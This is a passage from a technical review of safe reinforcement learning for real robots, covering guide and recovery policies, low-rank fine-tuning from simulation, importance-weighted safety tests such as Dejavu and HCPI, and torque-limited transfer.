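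Like SOOPER, SAILR ends the student's training episode when the backup takes over, although the real robot carries on. But SAILR gives the student a fixed penalty (−1 in the main theorem), however well the backup would have done. The final student's return is close to that of the best policy only if the best policy would rarely trigger the backup. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a 1 per cent chance of triggering it allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 100. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no conditions under which this chance falls to zero during learning.

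SAILR guarantees that if training works well, its student is almost as safe as the backup, even when the student runs without it. SOOPER lacks this guarantee because its safety theorem covers only the student and guide together.

SAILR's guarantee holds only if the student always has at least one action that doesn't trigger the backup. Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. A simple trigger based on predicted height prevented every violation during training, but the student was consistently unsafe without it, probably because every action triggered the backup in some states. A trigger based on planning several steps ahead produced safe students. All versions of SAILR had far fewer violations during training than the standard CMDP methods.

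*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a less drastic way to intervene. The program first searches for the action closest to the student's proposal among those the safety critic accepts, and uses a fallback policy only if the search fails.

### From simulated tasks to a real race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and two ordinary CMDP algorithms on five simulated tasks, including the pole, a walking humanoid and the race car. They trained each guide in one version of the simulator and continued learning in another with different physics. For the car, the first version left out the tyre forces, as in SPiDR's tests. All methods started from the same guide, with five runs per task.

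SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the pole task provided only small greyscale images and when the guide had learned from recorded data instead of a simulator.

Further tests examined what the results depend on:

- Three guides with different levels of caution all led to near-optimal performance within the budget on a navigation task.
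- Random errors of up to an eighth of the full range of each action did not push the cost over the budget on any of the five tasks. The guides had trained without this noise, which also violates the theorems' assumption of additive Gaussian disturbances.
- An ordinary CMDP algorithm combined with SOOPER's switching rule stayed safe but learned more slowly.

These results suggest that a cautious guide can tolerate some errors in the assumptions, but they don't show what happens when the guide is unsafe on the new system.

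In another test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task. SOOPER used a guide trained on the larger goal, while a version of SAILR used a hand-written backup that only braked. Both students started from the policy trained on the larger goal. Braking kept the robot safe, but the student learned more slowly than with the trained guide. Students that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when the trained guide protected them. A guide trained on a similar task is therefore useful as a starting point as well as a safeguard.

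SOOPER started with a guide from a simulator based on the race car's physics, then continued learning on the real car. Over five random seeds, the final reward was roughly twice the guide's, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. Staying within the budget doesn't rule out gentle contact with the tyres, because the cost of hitting one is proportional to the car's kinetic energy. A collision at 4 metres a second has 16 times the cost of one at 1 metre a second.

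The researchers repeated the experiment with a guide trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, roughly ten minutes of data. Performance again improved without exceeding the budget. This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast machine with delayed controls. But the real-car results cover only SOOPER, so they don't show whether SAILR or ordinary fine-tuning would have exceeded the budget.

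## Adapting the simulator's policy on the real machine

SaGui's students learn their task from scratch, which is slow. If engineers can simulate the real task, it is faster to train a policy for it in the simulator and then adjust that policy on the machine, with a recovery policy as backup. But each adjustment changes the policy, and the engineers have checked the safety of only the original version.

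### When a new student is necessary

A SaGui guide doesn't observe the goal, so each new task needs a new student. Yang and colleagues concluded that pre-training was insufficient even for policies that did observe the goal, but their test changed the task and kept the physics the same.

When a policy moves from a simulator to a robot, the reward usually stays the same but the physics changes. A robot that trots well in simulation already has most of the skill it needs, but ordinary fine-tuning can destroy that skill.

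### How fine-tuning ruins a good policy

*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* attributes the problem to the critic, which learned from simulated outcomes, so some of its estimates are wrong on the real machine. Training then moves the policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

Suppose the critic correctly values gentle braking at 6. Hard braking is worth 8 in the simulator but only 5 on the real floor, where the car slides. The critic still estimates 8, so the policy switches to hard braking. The car now slides into places it rarely visited in simulation, where the estimates are even less reliable, and the next update favours the most overrated action there. The researchers call this a "downward spiral". When they fine-tuned a simulated race car under slightly different physics, standard SAC's critic developed widespread overestimates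 as the driving got worse.

New data can correct the critic, but only if the policy doesn't change too much in the meantime. Suppose the program updates the critic $M$ times before each policy update, and each critic update multiplies the critic's error by at most $q$, a number below 1. If the error starts at size $e$, it distorts the policy update by at most

$$\beta_\pi\, C\, q^{M} e,$$

where $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate and $C$ measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy. With $q=0.95$, one critic update leaves 95 per cent of the error and 20 updates leave 36 per cent.

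A lower learning rate shrinks the useful part of a policy update as much as the harmful part. But the policy also changes less, so the critic has less to relearn before the next update. This analysis applies only when the critic is already fairly accurate. It explains why slow policy updates help, but doesn't guarantee that they will be safe.

### A recipe from more than 100 real runs

The same researchers tested remedies in more than 100 training runs on three real robots. A Franka arm had to lift a cube, a Unitree Go1 had to follow walking commands, and a race car had to park at a goal. Their recipe uses standard SAC with four precautions:

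- Train in thousands of randomised simulations. Go1 policies trained in 128 and in 8,192 parallel simulations did equally well in simulation, but the first was less stable on the real robot and earned much less reward.
- Keep the simulated data. At first, half of each training batch comes from the simulator, and this share gradually falls to zero.
- If the simulated data are unavailable, run the unchanged policy for 5 to 20 episodes before any training. The arm learned well without this step, but the Go1 and the car lost a lot of performance.
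- Update the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

The last precaution made the clearest difference. All three robots improved when the policy was updated more slowly than the critic, but none did when the two had the same learning rate and update frequency, even if the policy was left unchanged for the initial episodes. With the slower policy updates, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets, and the car parked faster and more precisely after 20 episodes.

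The Go1 result is partly artificial, because the researchers restricted the walking commands in simulation so that the policy would have something left to learn on the real robot. A policy trained on the full range of commands transferred well without fine-tuning.

None of these experiments had a cost budget, and people reset the robots and kept them safe. A learner that avoids the downward spiral will probably have fewer accidents than one that doesn't. But the car's original policy often overshot its goal, so if there were tyres behind the parking space, running that policy unchanged for five episodes would risk hitting them.

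### A small correction and a recovery policy

SLowRL, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, restricts how much of the policy can change. It freezes the weights $W_0$ that each layer of the neural network learned in simulation and adds a small trainable correction:

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output before the next nonlinear step. The technique, *low-rank adaptation*, comes from work on large language models. In the rank-1 version, $A$ is a single row of numbers and $B$ is a single column. $Ax$ is then one number, which measures how strongly the input matches the pattern in $A$, and the correction is $B$ multiplied by that number. A layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs has 32,768 frozen weights, but its correction has only 384. $B$ starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the policy it learned in simulation.

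This approach assumes that the robot learned to walk correctly in simulation, apart from a fairly simple mismatch with the real machine. Daneshmand and colleagues tried corrections of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rank 1 regained the original performance fastest, in 75 minutes, and the higher ranks did no better after 230 minutes. Correcting every layer worked better than correcting only some.

At every step, a separate program checks how far the robot's body is tilting. If the tilt exceeds a hand-set limit, a recovery policy takes over and brings the robot back to a stable stand. The recovery policy was trained in simulation with random masses, friction and external forces. The simulated robot started in a wide range of postures, and the policy received a large penalty whenever the robot left the safe range. Since the policy only has to make the robot stand, it can serve many tasks.

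### Falls while trotting and jumping

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SLowRL with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot had two tasks, trotting and jumping forward. The table gives the average number of failures during training over four random seeds. Failures include falls, collisions and joints going beyond their limits.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
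|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no safeguards | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with the tilt limit and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The paper's text and table disagree in places. The text has "x" where the table has 69.0, and 27 where the table has 17.5. According to the text, SLowRL had no failures in any seed, but in the table it averages 2.0 failures on the jump. The three methods rank in the same order in both.

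The safeguards prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three-quarters of those in jumping. The small correction prevented nearly all the rest. But Daneshmand and colleagues did not test the correction without the safeguards, so it is unclear how often SLowRL needed its recovery policy. Full fine-tuning may also have been at a disadvantage, because they started from a deliberately fragile policy and chose each method's learning rate for speed. The experiments with SAC suggest that slower updates might have caused fewer falls.

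Daneshmand and colleagues don't specify where they counted these failures, but it was probably in simulation, because the table includes trotting, which they did not fine-tune on the real robot. To imitate the move to a real robot, they trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Sim, and fine-tuned them in another, MuJoCo, which calculates contacts differently. In MuJoCo, SLowRL also regained the original performance in 38 per cent less time for the trot and 55 per cent less for the jump.

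On the real Go2, SLowRL fine-tuned only the jump. It raised the average reward from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, while full fine-tuning with the same safeguards levelled off near −15. This is good evidence that a small correction can speed up learning on a real robot, at least for one task. SLowRL does not count real falls separately, so the evidence for safety is much weaker.

A similar design gave a smaller advantage over full fine-tuning. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a Go2 robot that had learned to walk without them. They froze a policy of about 190,000 parameters and trained about 5,600 new ones for 30,000 steps, or ten minutes at 50 commands a second. In simulation, flat shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67.0 per cent of its barefoot speed, and training the new parameters raised it to 93.5 per cent. With four more unusual kinds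 of footwear, including skates, training the new parameters gave an average of 107.3 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent for full fine-tuning.

On the real robot, Tsuruhara and colleagues tested a command to walk backwards at 0.3 metres a second. The robot's speed rose from 0.10 to 0.25 metres a second, and nobody had to step in during training. The program kept the robot within a 3-by-2-metre area by always sending it towards points inside. There was no recovery policy, so a person would have had to pick the robot up after a fall. They therefore consider the method impractical for footwear that often makes the robot fall.

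Humanoids fall more easily than four-legged robots, and researchers have tried other ways to protect them. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a physical system that protects and guides a humanoid while it fine-tunes its walk. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the random part of each action in the new environment and lets the policy explore only inside a learned model. Its fine-tuning tests used another simulator as the new environment.

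### Whether to keep the simulator's critic

SLowRL has to correct the critic as well as the policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues froze the critic and trained only the policy, the robot never learned a good gait. The frozen critic's final loss was 0.2, about 29 times the 0.007 it reached when it could adapt, though they call the difference two orders of magnitude. If the loss is a mean squared error, as is usual, the typical error was about five times as large.

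This critic estimates reward, but a safety critic from the same simulator may well have the same problem. Daneshmand and colleagues report that learning the safe region purely in simulation was "often ineffective". The learned boundaries did not match real-world contacts and forces, so they set the tilt limit by hand. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how far off the boundaries were. Their recovery policy also came from a simulator, but it may be less sensitive to such errors because it can keep correcting the robot's posture, whereas a misplaced boundary delays the takeover every time.

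By contrast, *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found that the robot forgot what it had learned in simulation when the critic wasn't frozen. Its robots plan by predicting the results of many possible action sequences and scoring each one with reward estimates and the critic's value estimates, both learned in simulation. During 15 to 30 minutes of real practice, only the model that predicts the results changes. Performance improved steadily on two assembly tasks and two walking tasks, while it often collapsed with standard fine-tuning.

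The two results are compatible because the methods use the critic differently. A planner picks the best of several futures, so an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change its choice. SLowRL's updates compare the critic's estimates with what really happened, so the same error can distort them. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that even a planner's performance stops improving once its frozen estimates no longer distinguish good real outcomes from better ones.

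Enforcing a cost budget requires accurate cost estimates as well as a correct ranking of actions. Suppose two actions have real future costs of 2 and 6, and the critic estimates them as 1 and 3. The ranking is right, but with a budget of 5, both actions look safe. A frozen safety critic may therefore correctly identify the safer of two actions and still fail to trigger the switch to the guide policy in time.

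### Keeping the safety lessons of a randomised simulator

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train both the policy and the cost critic for safety in a randomised simulator, then keep training both on a real KUKA arm. On a reaching task, they cut the cost limit to a tenth of its simulated value before training on the arm began. The algorithm reduces cost when cost exceeds the limit, increases reward when cost is well below it, and balances the two in between.

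To stop the policy from forgetting its general skills, they add a penalty for changing important weights:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i-\tilde\rho_i)^2.$$

Here $\tilde\rho_i$ is a weight's value after training in the simulator, $\rho_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the simulator policy's choices depend on it. With $\lambda=1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if $F_i=10$, but only 0.0005 if $F_i=0.1$.

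In the reaching task, the arm moved two joints to reach four targets and practised on each in turn for 100 episodes. When it trained only for reward, it learned to speed up, overshot the targets, ran into the safety limits on its joints and did not recover. When it also trained to reduce cost, it met the stricter limit on average. Without the penalty on weight changes, it adapted faster but did worse on the targets it wasn't practising. Only the version with both cost reduction and the weight-change penalty beat the unadapted policy across all four targets. However, its caution made it slow down near targets and sometimes avoid one that was close to a joint limit.

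In a grasping task with five seeds, adaptation raised the real arm's success rate from 20 to 60 per cent and reduced the average collision penalty from 0.1 to 0.0 per step. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 20 per cent, so each seed may have had only one attempt. The box also stayed in one place during adaptation.

This method has no recovery policy. The arm learns from violations after they happen, which is acceptable if a violation means reaching a software limit set short of the mechanical one. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that the real system lies within the range of the randomised simulations, and the program cannot detect when this assumption is false.

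### Learning about failure from people

The safety knowledge in *Failure-Aware RL* comes from human demonstrations. For each task, a person spends 30 to 60 minutes steering a real Franka arm by remote control to demonstrate the task, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. The recovery policy learns from the recovery demonstrations, and a model that predicts failures learns from the task and failure demonstrations.

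If the model predicts too much risk in the next few steps, the recovery policy takes over. The model and the recovery policy both stay frozen during real training because there are too few failures to retrain them. The approach avoids the simulator's errors, but it requires making the real robot fail on purpose, which is easy when failure means a ball rolling out of bounds but unacceptable for a helicopter.

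Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, the safeguards reduced failures by 73.1 per cent compared with the same learning method without them. The researchers also report 11.3 per cent better performance and argue that replacing risky actions should help the robot learn. The table gives the average return before and after training.

| Task | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
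| Push a fragile object around a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Push an object past a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kick a ball without losing it | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The 11.3 per cent is the protected policies' average improvement over their starting points. The unprotected policies improved by 15.0 per cent by the same calculation. The protected policies finished ahead on two tasks, but they also started ahead. Returns vary a lot between episodes, so the difference in improvement may be due to chance. The reduction in failures is a much stronger result than the gain in performance.

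In simulation, the safeguards reduced the number of episodes with a failure by 43.6 per cent on average. Replacing the predictive model with a safety critic like the one in Recovery RL made such episodes 14 to 92 per cent more common. The largest increase was in the soccer task, where a rolling ball makes outcomes harder to predict.

They also fine-tuned the same starting policy with three standard algorithms for constrained problems. The good starting policy was little help to these algorithms. On one pushing task, they finished with returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for the new method.

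### Choosing between fine-tuning and a new student

These results limit SaGui's finding about pre-training but don't overturn it. Pre-training had trouble in SaGui's tests partly because the critic was left over from the old task. An outdated critic also causes the downward spiral on real robots, but updating the policy more slowly and retaining data largely prevent it. The same precautions might have helped in SaGui's tests, though the program would have had to recalculate the stored rewards for the new goal.

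If the simulator includes the real task, fine-tuning is the better choice for getting the task done quickly. The real robots in this section improved within about ten minutes to an hour. A SaGui student would need hours even on the easiest map, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. If the task is unknown until the robot arrives, or changes every day, training a new student with a guide makes more sense.

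The robot still needs a safeguard during fine-tuning. The KUKA arm that trained only for reward learned to hit its limits even though it started with a fairly cautious policy. SOOPER can combine fine-tuning with a safeguard, since its student can start as a copy of the simulator's policy while the original stays fixed as the guide. A separate recovery policy is simpler and can serve many tasks if the robot has a safe state to return to. A four-legged robot can nearly always stand still, but a car at speed may not have room to stop.

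## Testing a policy on real data before it acts

A simulator with the wrong friction can't reliably show whether a fine-tuned policy is still safe, so Dejavu, the method of Tangri and Calliess, uses data from the real car. A policy that engineers already know to be safe, the *baseline*, keeps driving the car while a simulator trains a replacement, the *candidate*. Dejavu uses recordings of the baseline to calculate an upper limit on how unsafe the candidate would be on the real car. The candidate takes over only if this limit is within the safety budget. It then becomes the new baseline, and the process repeats.

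### Estimating a cost without incurring it

Suppose a car can pass a tyre by a short route or a long one. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the baseline took the short route 200 times and hit the tyre in 20 of them. It took the long route 800 times and hit the tyre in 8. Its average cost was 0.028. The candidate would take the short route 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, so each short-route episode should count $0.3/0.2=1.5$ times and each long-route episode $0.7/0.8=0.875$ times. The candidate's estimated cost is

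$$\frac{20\times1.5+8\times0.875}{1000}=0.037.$$

These ratios are importance weights, which SaGui also uses when it trains a student on the guide's data. The program can compute them from the two policies' exact action probabilities, without estimating how likely a collision is on either route. The recorded outcomes come from the real floor, where an action has the same chance of each outcome whichever policy chooses it, so the simulator's errors cannot bias the estimate.

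In a longer episode, the candidate reaches a given moment only if it has also chosen all the earlier actions, so the program multiplies the ratios. For a baseline $\pi$ and a candidate $\tilde\pi$, the weight at step $t$ and the estimated cost of an episode are

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t,$$

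where $H$ is the number of recorded steps and $\rho_{\max}$ is a cap. If no weight ever reaches the cap, the average of $X$ over many baseline episodes equals the candidate's real cost return, apart from costs after step $H$, which discounting makes negligible if $H$ is 1,000.

### Why the candidate must stay close to the baseline

If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take each recorded action, an episode's weight grows to $1.2^{20}\approx38$ after 20 steps, so it counts as much as 38 episodes with a weight of 1. If each ratio is 0.8, the weight falls to about 0.01. A few episodes would soon dominate the average, which would then need an enormous amount of data to stabilize.

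The cap prevents this, but it can make a dangerous candidate look safe. Suppose the baseline drives between two tyres in 1 per cent of episodes and hits one each time, at a cost of 1, while the candidate would do so in half of its episodes. Weighting those episodes by 50 gives the candidate's correct average cost, 0.5. Tangri and Calliess cap the weight at about 2.72, which would reduce the estimate to 0.027.

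Uncapped weights average exactly 1, so a capped average well below 1 is a warning sign. In this example the capped weights average 0.53, so nearly half of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the estimate. Capping each step's ratio separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 per step, the estimate could never exceed the baseline's own cost, so the test could not detect that a candidate is more dangerous than the baseline.

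Dejavu therefore keeps the candidate close to the baseline. During training in the simulator, it subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies from the candidate's reward. This limits the policy to improving in small steps, each of which needs its own test.

### Tests with a fixed amount of data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already used importance weights to decide whether to deploy a policy. Its method, HCPI, limits the probability of returning a policy that performs below a chosen level. HCPI uses a fifth of the recordings to find a candidate and the rest to test it, because a search that tries thousands of policies on the same data will find some that look good by luck.

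HCPI can use an exact confidence bound, which the same researchers introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), or one of two approximate bounds. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem, the exact bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with a better search. When HCPI was run repeatedly with an approximate bound, it improved the policy after as few as 50 episodes. It wrongly approved policies less than 0.6 per cent of the time on Mountain Car, against an allowed 5 per cent, and never in the other two case studies, one of which used real web advertising data.

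HCPI's tests fix the amount of data in advance. If a good candidate narrowly fails after 300 episodes, engineers will want to record 100 more and test again. But a 95 per cent bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong at each test, so an unsafe candidate that is tested repeatedly may eventually pass by chance.

### A bet that the candidate is safe

Dejavu's test allows for any number of looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, before each episode, that the estimated cost will be below the budget. The program divides $X$ by its largest possible value to get a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and converts the budget to the same scale as $m$. After each episode, it multiplies the gambler's money by

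$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y),$$

where $\lambda$ is a stake that may depend only on earlier episodes. If the candidate's true average cost is $m$ or more, the gambler has no advantage. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that the money *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. This covers every moment at which the program might look, so it can check after each batch and stop as soon as the money reaches the target.

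Suppose $m$ is 0.2, the stake is 0.625 and the permitted error $\alpha$ is 0.0375, so the target is 26.7. An episode with $Y=0.05$ multiplies the money by 1.094, and 37 such episodes in a row reach the target. A bad episode with $Y=0.5$ multiplies it by 0.81, which cancels the gains from two or three good ones.

Progress is much slower in Dejavu's benchmarks, because an episode's largest possible cost is far above the budget. With a budget of 5 and episodes of 1,000 steps, $m$ is only 0.018. At the error level of Dejavu's first test, even a candidate with no costs needs at least 427 episodes. One with an estimated cost return of 4 needs more than 2,100 on average, but the program records at most 1,024 new episodes per test. Many of the candidates it rejects are therefore safe, but their cost returns are too close to the budget for the test to prove it. To save data, the program also stops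 a test early when the remaining episodes are unlikely to bring the money up to the target.

The simulator's quality matters only at this stage. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates with little or no margin on the real system, and these take longer to pass or never do. The simulation lemma gives a lower bound on this margin. A poor simulator does not change the chance of approving an unsafe candidate.

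### Sharing the permitted error among endless tests

A deployed robot may go through this cycle for years, and every test adds some risk of a wrong approval. The 2015 paper on HCPI stated that the chance of at least one unsafe approval was at most $2\delta$ over any number $k$ of tests with error probability $\delta$ each. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 tests, so it no longer limits the chance of an unsafe approval.

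Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total for the robot's whole lifetime, $\alpha=0.075$ in their experiments, and divide it among the tests. In the simplest schedule, test number $k$, counting from 0, gets

$$\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)},$$

or 0.0375, 0.0125, 0.00625, 0.00375 and so on. However many tests there are, these shares never add up to more than 0.075. They shrink fast, though. The tenth test gets only 0.0007, so the gambler's money would have to grow nearly 1,500-fold.

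After a rejection, Dejavu keeps the recordings and tests the next candidate on them. After an approval, it discards the recordings, which came from the old baseline, but passes the successful test's share of the allowed error on to the next test. Passing on this share is valid because the guarantee concerns only the first unsafe approval. If all the approvals so far were safe, none has used up its share, and if one was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed.

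The first test gets a level of 0.01875, which is half of 0.0375, and the program reserves the other half for later candidates in case the first is rejected. If the first candidate passes, the second test gets 0.027, about twice its share under the simple schedule. If every candidate passes, the level rises towards 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

With these rules, the probability that Dejavu ever deploys a policy whose real cost return exceeds the budget is at most 0.075, plus the probability that the first baseline was unsafe. The proof relies on four assumptions:

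- The cost of a step has a known maximum.
- The cumulative weight never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate using recordings of the current baseline or the results of earlier tests on them. Engineers may not even respond to a rejection by making the next candidate more cautious.
- The first baseline is safe.

Episodes must also be independent, with the same dynamics and the same mix of starting states throughout. A car whose tyres wear down breaks this condition, as does a robot that never resets.

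The second assumption failed in the experiments, where the capped weights averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks instead of 1. Tangri and Calliess prove a limit on how much cost the cap can leave out of the estimate. If those averages applied at every step, the limits would be 20, 8 and 1.3, compared with budgets of 5, 8 and 1.4. The true limits are probably lower, because the cap removes less weight early in an episode, when costs count most. The omitted cost would also reach the limit only if all the missing weight fell on steps with the maximum cost. Still, the theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, and the program doesn't reject a candidate for having too low an average weight.

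### Three benchmarks with a simulated reality

The "real" systems in the experiments were also simulated. In each benchmark, one version of a task served as the simulator and a less forgiving version served as the real system. The researchers drew new parameters for the second version for each of 20 seeds.

| Task | What costs 1 per step | Budget | How "reality" differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah runs forward | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, less mass and damping |
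| PointGoal robot drives to a goal | Entering one of 16 hazards | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, a one-step delay |
| IcyLake agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

CPO, which learned directly on the "real" system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget. HCPI was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among simulators, also stayed safe, though it retrained its policy repeatedly and deployed every version without testing it. Dejavu kept to its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods.

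Dejavu needed a lot of data to achieve this, averaging 9.6 million "real" steps on the half-cheetah task, equivalent to 44 hours of driving at the race car's 60 commands a second. SPiDR used no "real" steps for training. But Tangri and Calliess tried several strengths of SPiDR's penalty on the "real" system to choose one for each task, and left those trials out of the count. On a real robot, the trials with a weak penalty could have been dangerous.

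Twenty runs are also too few to check the guarantee closely. The guarantee allows a 10 per cent chance of failure, including 2.5 percentage points for the first baseline, so two unsafe runs out of 20 would not be surprising. The experiments give stronger evidence that Dejavu can improve a policy at all under such a strict test, which HCPI barely did.

### Choosing among finished policies

Hundreds of recorded episodes per test is too many for some robots. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses far fewer, but runs the new policies on the real robot to find out how safe they are.

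The method first builds a collection of policies in simulation, one for each of many possible goals. For a robot arm that hits a hockey puck, a goal is the place where the puck should stop. An evolutionary search tries each policy under several levels of friction and records its worst safety score, here the puck's smallest distance from the table's edge. For each goal, the search keeps the policy with the best worst-case score.

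On the real robot, a statistical model called a Gaussian process starts from the simulated scores and corrects them after each trial. It predicts a safety score $\mu$ for every policy, with an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the program considers only policies for which $\mu-\kappa\sigma$ is above the safety limit. If the puck must stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge and $\kappa$ is 2, the program allows a policy with a predicted distance of 18 centimetres and an uncertainty of 3, because $18-2\times3=12$. It would rule the policy out if the uncertainty were 5, because $18-2\times5=8$.

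For example, a simulated asteroid lander had to learn to hover at 100 metres under unknown gravity without ever dropping below 40 metres. It hovered at about 200 metres on its first trial and then gradually moved lower.

On a real KUKA arm, SafeAPT had no violations in eight experiments of up to 15 shots each, and its best shots earned 97 per cent of the maximum reward on average. Fifteen shots take little more than two minutes. Without the learned safety model, there were 4.4 violations per experiment, and when the collection came from only one simulated friction value, there were 3.0. In simulation, though, SafeAPT averaged one violation in every three experiments of 20 trials with an arm that had to reach past four forbidden regions.

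If the Gaussian process is accurate, each trial with $\kappa=2$ has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation. Kaushik and colleagues assume this accuracy. On the first trial, the prediction comes entirely from the simulator, so a large enough simulator error can cause an accident before real data can correct the prediction. SafeAPT needs so little data because it relies on its model generalising from one policy to its neighbours, which Dejavu's test does not.

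### An intermediate stage with a shield

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a stage called the "Lab" between the simulator and the real world, much as car makers use test tracks before public roads. The Lab is more realistic than the simulator, and safety already matters there. The paper's robot navigates rooms using camera images.

In the simulator, the robot learns a task policy, a backup policy and a safety critic. In the Lab, the critic's predictions trigger the backup, as in Recovery RL. Recovery RL trains its critic only on whether a collision happened, but Hsu and colleagues use *reachability analysis* to train theirs on how close the robot came to a collision, so it can learn from near misses. Compared with critics trained on collisions alone, their critic reduced safety violations by up to 77 per cent in the Lab and 38 per cent in later tests.

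The Lab stage also produces a certificate, which is a lower bound on how well the robot will do in rooms it has never seen. The robot trains a family of policies that differ in a hidden variable, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a learned "skill". Fine-tuning changes how often the robot draws each policy, and a statistical theory called PAC-Bayes then gives the lower bound. These bounds were between 70 and 90 per cent. The researchers also ran a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces.

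This certificate covers an average over new rooms of the same kind as those in the Lab, whereas Dejavu's covers one policy on one system. This average is useful for a household robot that has to work in thousands of homes, but it doesn't guarantee safety in any particular home, and even a bound of 90 per cent allows one failure in ten. If real rooms differ systematically from the Lab's, the bound no longer applies.

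### Starting with little force

A robot can also try an unproven policy while it is too weak to do much damage. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) start a robot arm with a low limit on motor torque and raise the limit as the arm builds a record of safe operation. They assume that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit $T$. If the arm breaks a safety rule in a fraction $p$ of its steps, the expected damage is at most $pT$, which must stay below a chosen limit $D$.

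After each round of practice, the program measures $p$ and adds the most it could rise because of the higher torque and because of the change in the policy. It then sets

$$T=\frac{D}{p+\Delta p_{\text{torque}}+\Delta p_{\text{policy}}}.$$

With $D=0.5$, a measured rate of 0.10 and possible increases of 0.05 and 0.13, the new torque limit is about 1.8 newton-metres. In the experiments, the researchers also let the limit rise by at most 5 per cent per round. When they left out either prediction in simulation, the arm exceeded the damage limit.

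Held and colleagues tested the method on a PR2 robot that had to swirl a cup of almonds without spilling. Over five repetitions of about eight minutes each, the robot dropped an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. The method is supposed to start with the torque limit $T$ below the damage limit $D$, so that even an arm that breaks the rule at every step stays within $D$. The real robot had too much friction to move at such a low torque, so they started with $T$ at 1.8 and $D$ at 1.3. The first round was therefore safe only if the arm broke the rule less than 72 per cent of the time. All three runs stayed within the damage limit.

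Low force is a sensible precaution for a robot arm, and low speed for a car. Limiting power in the same way doesn't help a helicopter, which needs most of its power just to stay in the air.

### Certifying the first policy

Dejavu needs a safe baseline before it can test anything, and SOOPER's online safeguard needs a safe guide. A guide trained in a simulator is an obvious candidate, but someone must show that it is safe on the real machine.

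For two of their benchmarks, Tangri and Calliess trained the first baseline in the simulator with a smaller budget, 0.5 instead of 5 for the half-cheetah and 1 instead of 8 for PointGoal. They chose these budgets after trying two options for 64 episodes each under the most adverse "real" conditions. They then ran the policy for 256 episodes on the "real" system and applied the betting test to the policy's own costs, which requires no importance weights. This was harmless because the "real" system was also a simulation. On a real car, an untested policy would be driving from the first episode. With a budget of 5, even a policy that never incurs a cost needs more than 140 episodes to pass. The car has no protection from the test during those episodes, because engineers can only use the result to decide whether to rely on the guide afterward.

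The protection has to come from somewhere else, such as a person with a stop button, a simple hand-written controller or a low torque limit. But Dejavu can evaluate an action only if the baseline sometimes takes it, so recordings of a guide at low torque cannot be used to certify a candidate that uses more torque. Replacing the tyres with foam blocks of the same size would probably work better. The guide could then drive at full speed without damaging the car, and the recordings would show how often it hits something.

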